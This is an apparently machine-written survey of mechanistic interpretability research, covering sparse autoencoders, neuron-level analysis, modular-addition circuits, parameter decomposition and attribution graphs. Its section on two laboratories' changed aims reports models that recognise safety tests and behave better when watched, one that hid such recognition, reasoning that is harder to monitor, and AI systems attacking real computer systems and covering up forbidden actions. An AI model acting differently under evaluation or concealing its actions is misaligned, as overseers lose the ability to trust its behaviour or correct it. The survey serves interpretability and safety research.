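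One problem with the autoencoder is that its features depend on the length of the list. With a list of 512, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. The splits were meaningful. Of the three features, one favoured letters, another favoured digits, and the last responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. But larger lists kept producing finer features, and one had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts.

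The loss itself makes splitting more likely. Suppose "the" and "physics text" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1. Representing both adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "the, in physics", pointing halfway between them with strength √2, rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41λ. A longer list of features has room for more of these combinations. Bricken and colleagues accept that the penalty may have this effect, though they suspect that the model also treats "the" in physics partly as a separate case. If they are right, the network may not have a definite number of features.

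The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. The 4,096-feature version kept 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the error, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that inserting an autoencoder usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with under a tenth of the computing power. Still, analyzing individual neurons seemed worse, and as late as October 2026 the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described a consensus that researchers had to move beyond them as the unit of analysis.

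### The return to single neurons

Part of the case against neurons rested on measuring the wrong values. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of a feed-forward part, after the network has mixed its neurons' contributions together, instead of the neurons' own activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes Llama 3.1 8B follow "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked the parts of the network by estimated influence, kept the top few, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained. Using the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method as well, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features.

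Elhage and colleagues had already given a mathematical reason for this difference. The network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. The residual stream has no special axes, because rotating all its vectors and undoing the rotation in the matrices that read them would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

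Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The "state" group was less convincing because changing it never altered the top answer.

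Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two totals, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

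The essay also disputes the evidence that first suggested superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there to retrieve later, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it. InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99–100% of that layer became easy to interpret.

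A more direct test compares versions of the retrained model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Cammarata found that the smallest versions had broader neurons rather than more tangled ones. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. If networks responded to a shortage of neurons by making unrelated features share them, the smallest versions should have been the most tangled.

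Instead of superposition, the essay proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The explanation fits many cases, but it also makes the 90% figure easier to reach, because someone can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. A person who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated. A blind test, with scorers who didn't know what a neuron was supposed to detect, would be more persuasive.

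In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, sends each token to a few experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the model's error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron tested. One neuron, for example, fires on the percent sign in discussions of the wealth of "the 1%". Given such a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

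In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, study what a neuron contributes when it fires rather than what makes it fire. They translate each neuron's fixed output vector into words with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way of reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. One neuron in Llama adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). It looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that make it fire. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

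The "John" neuron is clean by the new standard but would have scored badly by the 2023 one, under which a neuron's score also depended on whether the inputs that activated it had anything in common. Both standards are reasonable, but the 1% figure from the new one cannot show that the 2023 figures were wrong. The 1% also does not count neurons that contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

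### Overlap in the residual stream

Superposition and readable neurons may both be real, in different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Superposition is more necessary in the stream because a layer's neurons only have to hold what that layer computes, while the stream has to carry contributions from many layers. Granite's stream has 4,096 dimensions and far more neurons than that contribute to it, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

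Noise is another reason, because each neuron already reads from a stream in which features interfere slightly. If the neurons overlapped as well, the interference would increase, and Linsefors thinks correcting it would probably use more of the network than the extra features were worth. Linsefors also cites work on parameter decomposition that split the parameters into simple pieces and found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward parts than there were neurons.

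The argument applies to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity needs no superposition anywhere. It rests mostly on toy models, and Linsefors presents it as a current belief. But it explains why the same researchers could find neurons readable and still need tools like the J-lens to interpret the stream.

### Weak activations, easy tests and familiar text

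Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that a polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to only one thing if researchers examine only its strongest activations, so their scorer judged samples from the whole range of activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing", and puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% when only strong activations count. Autoencoder features have the same problem. When the Arabic feature was barely active, only a quarter of the tokens were Arabic.

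Tigges and colleagues reasonably reply that weak activations matter little if the model runs almost as well without them. They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But their reply depends heavily on the 92.2% figure, which came from one model.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each had to keep for each token to hold the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every model family that doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design.

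| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on how neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts chosen for each token, and left intact another expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. The finding that most activations are dispensable still holds, but in a weaker form.

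Another doubt is that the experts' neurons may look selective only because the routing step has already sorted the text. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method in two other models with experts, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

The 95% accuracy was measured against random text, which made the test easy. Almost no random passage is about the wealth of the 1%, so a judge can score well by recognising the topic. Suppose a neuron activates on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly select 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly select 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of the selected passages would activate the neuron.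 A harder test would use passages on the same topic that don't activate the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The result is better evidence than the 95%, because knowing only the topic would not be enough to predict the right value at each token.

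All of these results also depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand networks largely to anticipate surprising behaviour. They ask for tests on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. An average over ordinary text could hide that a neuron does one thing almost everywhere and another in those cases.

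Some older evidence still counts against using neurons to explain a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the main directions in which the activations vary. Since Cammarata attributes much of the mess to old architectures, AlexNet is a weak counterexample to claims about recent language models.

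On balance, the 2026 studies suggest that neurons can be useful units of analysis. Arora and colleagues, Goodfire and the Anthropic researchers used different methods and reached compatible results, at least for strong activations. The 90% figure is much less certain because it comes from preliminary audits by the person who proposed the theory, and inneratom-ai has announced a study to check it.

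### From readable neurons to a readable network

Readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search and worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods.

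Explaining a whole computation is harder, partly because it involves so many neurons. At one description per second, a person would need more than three days to read about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. Even for the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues had to pick 23 neurons out of 257 by hand, and they say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is readable, but only in pieces.

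Both neurons and autoencoder features are also easiest to interpret if a direction means the same thing wherever it appears. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but adding them together steered it towards an unrelated one. A model can therefore respond to the same direction in very different ways, which a label such as "adds John" would not capture. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the result does not show that ordinary neurons do.

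Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be hard to read. One part of the network influences a later part through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on how much the direction the first writes to overlaps with the direction the second reads from. In a crowded stream these overlaps can't all be zero, just as each of the three features in the plane gave a reading of −0.5 for the others. Some large connections therefore do nothing useful, or join parts that are never active together. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Someone reading the parameters could tell such connections from the ones that matter only by measuring what each one does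 when the model runs.

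## How much of a trained network has been explained from its parameters?

Researchers have come closest to explaining an entire network from its parameters in models that do a single arithmetic operation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (addition modulo 113).

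Their main network had one layer, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the answers to the training sums but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Since the training data did not include those answers, the parameters had to contain some method for working them out.

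### Addition on a circle

The network places each number on a circle. The vector for the number a contains, in effect, cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention and feed-forward parts then combine the two points by the school formulas for adding angles:

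cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is a weighted sum, which a weight matrix can compute. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens only when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer.

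The week is small enough to work through by hand. If Sunday is 0, Friday is 5, and Friday plus four days gives 9. The scores below use w = 2πk/7 with two frequencies.

| Candidate answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Sunday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 (Monday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 (Tuesday) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 (Wednesday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
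| 4 (Thursday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 (Friday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 (Saturday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at Tuesday but differ on the other days, so adding them widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers, because any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost equal to the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

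Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the parameters. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores could contain 113 independent patterns. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced it with an error of under 0.55%. The signals these patterns pick up from the neurons matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with 93% to 98% of the variation explained. When the researchers removed the ten patterns' share of the neuron activations, the network's error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

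They also replaced the network's scores with a sum of five cosines, and the error on unseen sums fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. If this formula were only a rough summary, the error should have risen, so the drop suggests that most of what the formula leaves out is noise.

The explanation also accounts for why the network succeeded so late. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circle method grew stronger, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the parameters during training, then removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

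Even this account is incomplete. A single frequency explained most of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but the other 79 fit less well. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, even though people already completely understood the task the network performs.

### Other networks, other procedures

Another network trained on the same task may not add angles this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had to weight both numbers equally and learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

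The Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)) is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This point lies inside the circle, along a line at half the total angle. The neurons then double the angle, and the score for each answer comes out as

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, which is a problem when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left and 91.4% with three. The Clock network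 got all of them right with three.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had not thought of the Pizza formula might have accepted the Clock formula as a decent approximation, although it describes a calculation that this network does not perform.

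Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others that used methods without a circle. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to another.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that the methods share a common structure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each neuron responds to answers within an arc of one circle, and the arcs for different frequencies overlap at the right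 answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, six frequencies chosen at random give a 90% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of a million, 13 frequencies are enough. The proof assumes that each neuron follows a wave of one frequency, which they confirmed in networks with one to four layers.

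This is a general principle of the kind Rosenbloom asks for, but it describes a strategy and leaves out the steps. For example, it does not explain why a damaged Pizza network fails on numbers that lie opposite each other, while a damaged Clock network does not. Explaining that requires knowing which of the two circuits the network contains.

An explanation of a network's parameters can depend heavily on the choice of coordinates, as modular multiplication shows. The parameters of networks that learned it seemed to use nearly every frequency, so researchers concluded that the method was messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had used the wrong kind of frequency analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis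 uses the exponents instead of the numbers, the same few clean waves appear as for addition, and the network turns out to be adding the exponents on a circle.

So a network that looks tangled may only need a better description. It helped, though, that mathematicians have known about these exponents for centuries. Known mathematics also helped in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which found the trigonometric method in a small image generator that draws the answer to a sum. In each case the researchers could look for mathematics they already knew, but nobody has equivalent mathematics for most of what a language model does.

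### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to make the vague claim "we understand this network" exact. They ask for a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, and measure how long the proof takes to check and how close the figure is to the true accuracy.

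Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this is the longest kind of proof. For a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63, it means checking about 16.8 million lists. Stating that "accuracy is at least 0%" requires no checking, but it is useless. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can prove a useful minimum accuracy with less work than checking every list. For instance, they might show that attention always favours larger numbers by a certain margin, which covers millions of lists in one step.

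Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a proven minimum closer to the true accuracy. A proof can't be persuasive without being right, so judging explanations by such proofs avoids accepting ones that are plausible but unfaithful.

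The main obstacle they found was that small errors accumulate. Every explanation simplifies, and each simplification leaves a small error with no pattern. Suppose a proof leaves out 1,000 numbers, each of which could shift a score by 0.01 up or down. In practice these shifts mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.3. But the proof has to allow for the worst case, a shift of 10, which could be too large for the proof to be useful.

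The feed-forward part of the Pizza network is a good example of what a shorter argument looks like. Zhong and colleagues established that it doubles the angle by listing its outputs for all possible inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) asks how it does so, and finds that the neurons carry out a rough numerical integration. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle φ, and adding up their weighted outputs approximates an integral over a full turn:

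∫ ReLU(cos(x − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2x)

The output depends on 2x, twice the input angle x. One identity replaces a table of results and would still hold for a much larger modulus.

The claim to be proved about a chatbot is hard even to state, because "gives helpful answers" lacks the exact meaning of "finds the largest number". Compact proofs are therefore still mostly an ideal for large networks, though they can serve as a demanding standard for small ones.

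### Splitting a language model's parameters into pieces

The most ambitious attempt to explain a language model from its parameters is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to describe the parameters that produce a network's activations, whereas sparse autoencoders describe the activations themselves. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and looks for the few that matter for each token.

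Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which looks for one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A two-by-two example shows how this works:

| Weight matrix | = Piece A | + Piece B |
|---|---|---|
| 3  1 | 2  2 | 1  −1 |
| 1  3 | 2  2 | −1  1 |

Piece A responds to the sum of the two input numbers, and piece B to the difference between them. For the input (1, 1), the difference is zero, so B contributes nothing and A alone gives the full output, (4, 4). For the input (1, −1), only B contributes. Splitting the matrix into its top and bottom rows would also give pieces that add up to the original, but both inputs would then require both pieces, so the first split is a more compact description of the matrix.

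The method looks for a split that meets four conditions:

1. The pieces add up to the original parameters.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
3. The pieces that matter are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other pieces remain.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

In a real network nobody knows in advance which pieces matter, so the researchers train a second network to predict it. At every position in the text, this network gives each piece a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. In general, the method may multiply a piece by any number m between g and 1, which turns a weight matrix W into

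W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + m₃P₃ + …

where the P's are the pieces. Training lowers the importances as far as it can while keeping the altered model's output close to the original's. A further penalty applies to pieces that matter on many inputs. It discourages the method from packing two unrelated jobs into one piece.

The third condition matters most because it rules out decompositions that match the model's output without reflecting how the model works. For example, someone could make up a separate piece for every text in the training data, designed to give the right output for that text, and mark all the other pieces as unimportant for it. These pieces would reproduce the model perfectly, but they would only be a giant lookup table. Switching off all the unimportant pieces together would not reveal the problem, but leaving some of them on would, because they would spoil the output.

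Testing every combination of thousands of pieces is impossible, so the researchers choose some values of m at random and search for others that cause the largest error. The search adjusts m step by step in whichever direction increases the error, which is why the method is called "adversarial". A decomposition that still works under the worst values found is more likely to work for the combinations that nobody tested.

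This approach also seems to avoid a weakness of sparse autoencoders, which keep producing finer features as they are allowed more of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their method eight times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed. The network may therefore have a more definite number of parts than the autoencoder results suggested, though the evidence comes from small models.

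### What the pieces recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. This produced 9,972 live pieces. On average, the model needed about 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. One in the second layer's attention part responds to the word "it", and another responds to "is" and similar verbs. Together they detect phrases such as "it is". The researchers also found a pair of pieces that makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. The pair operates across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the mechanism. Deleting the pair's contribution removed the effect in all of those heads.

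With only the important pieces switched on, the model's average error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers applied the importance values. The probability the model typically assigned to the correct next token fell from about 6.7% to between 4.9% and 5.3%.

That loss is larger than it sounds because the last improvements in a language model take by far the most compute, so the researchers also report the share of training compute recovered. They find the point in the original model's training when its error matched the rebuilt model's, and calculate the fraction of total training compute used by then. A score of 10% means that the rebuilt model predicts only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training, measured by compute.

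| Pieces switched on | Error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the small remainder they fail to cover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The range that Bushnaq and colleagues give, 8% to 27%, mixes two different situations. In the 27% case, the supposedly unimportant pieces are still partly on and evidently still help. The 205 pieces meant to explain a prediction recover about 12% when they work alone, which is the better measure of how much the explanation captures.

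Few other projects have reported this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues found one, in which researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features, and recovered 10%. Their own method did about as well while handling every layer at once, which is encouraging. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, and a tenth of its training compute would still produce a capable system. The models are so different that the two percentages give little basis for ranking the methods.

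A longer attack broke the decomposition by altering only pieces that the method had marked as unimportant. The researchers measured how far the attacked model's probabilities had moved from the original's, where 0 means no difference. This difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. At 25, the tokens that the original model favours typically get less than a ten-billionth of their original probability.

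Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance is the wrong goal. Thousands of idle pieces each interfere very slightly with the output, and an attacker can make these effects add up in a way that would never happen by chance. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with small leftover errors in their proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument is fair, but it doesn't settle how much resistance is enough, and they say they don't know. They had hoped to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model, but that requires the pieces left over from one explanation to do no harm in another, which is still uncertain.

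The researchers also tested whether they understood the pieces well enough to change the model by hand. One piece helps the model complete emoticons such as ":)". They rewrote its output so that the model would produce "o" after the colon instead, and it did. For comparison, they made the same change by training two thin added matrices, like those used for Centaur. With 947 training examples, the trained version had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects nearby in the text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this example because few pieces dealt with emoticons, so it shows only that such editing is possible.

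### Attribution graphs

Knowing which pieces a model uses is not enough to know what it does with them, so researchers usually go on to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of a network influenced one another while it processed one prompt. Each node is an active feature or piece, and each arrow shows how strongly one node contributed to another. Researchers then delete the weak arrows and try to read the rest as a chain of steps.

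In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replaced the model's feed-forward parts with a more readable substitute, trained to imitate those parts using only a few features at a time. They estimated that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples came from that quarter, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

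Attribution graphs also have a deeper limit, which Bushnaq and colleagues point out in their own graphs. An arrow shows that one part influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them. When both inputs to the threshold unit are on, the graph would look the same whether the unit computed AND or OR. Nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph without running the model, whereas anyone can add two numbers with the Clock formula and a calculator.

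The usual ways of calculating the arrows can mislead too. They often measure how much the output would change if each part changed very slightly. If an attention head already takes almost all its information from one token, a slight change to a part can make almost no difference, so its arrow is weak even when removing the part would change the answer.

### Two laboratories change their aims

On 1 December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The first author, Neel Nanda, had done most of the work on modular addition. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the new view is that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

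The team gave two reasons. Rapid progress in AI had created new problems that interpretability could help with immediately. They also thought that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, while a nearly full account of a network still seemed far out of reach. They now choose a practical task, such as detecting or changing a particular behaviour, and judge a method by whether it helps with that task.

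Anthropic researchers changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved on safety tests without needing to know how the whole network worked. The model had scored 0% for misbehaviour on some of these tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

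The DeepMind team was disappointed by sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. It had measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations, but later realised that nobody knew how useful a given level of accuracy was. The autoencoders often did poorly on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected detectors built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar text, but they mostly did not. The share of training compute recovered has the same problem as a measure, since no one knows whether 12% is enough to catch a dangerous behaviour.

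Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected. One commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding practical benefits steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. In the announcement, the team wrote that it couldn't rule out achieving the ambitious goal with more time and investment, and it didn't ask others to stop pursuing it. Goodfire published its parameter decomposition the following spring.

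Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year after DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey writes that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of his explanation is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but much of it concerns urgency.

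Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators need to find out what led to the particular action, and they can't wait for a theory of the whole network.

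The two announcements are therefore weaker evidence against full explanation than they might seem. Both teams found it harder than they had hoped and had more pressing work, but neither reported a result showing that it can't be done.

Some of Anthropic's newer work translates activations directly into English instead of analyzing parameters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

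A description must carry information about the activations if the second copy can rebuild them from it, but the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being accurate as a reader would understand them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

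## How far can explanations that score parts of the input be trusted?

Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a loan applicant's income, for its share in the output. It is an older approach than analysing a network's internal workings, and it takes much less effort. Some of the methods need only a model's outputs, so anyone can apply them without understanding the network. People already act on the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis.

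### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Training uses derivatives of the error with respect to the parameters. A gradient explanation holds the parameters fixed and takes the derivative of the output f with respect to each input:

score of input j = ∂f/∂xⱼ

This measures how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly. The trouble is that a confident model may barely react to a slight change in the very feature that made it confident. Integrated gradients, a variant from 2017, starts from a baseline x̄ that stands for missing information, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

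score of input j = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, treats the model as a sealed box. The program makes many altered copies z of the input, for example by deleting random words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, choosing the w's to make this total as small as possible:

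Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so g only has to approximate the model near the original. The fitted values of w are the scores.

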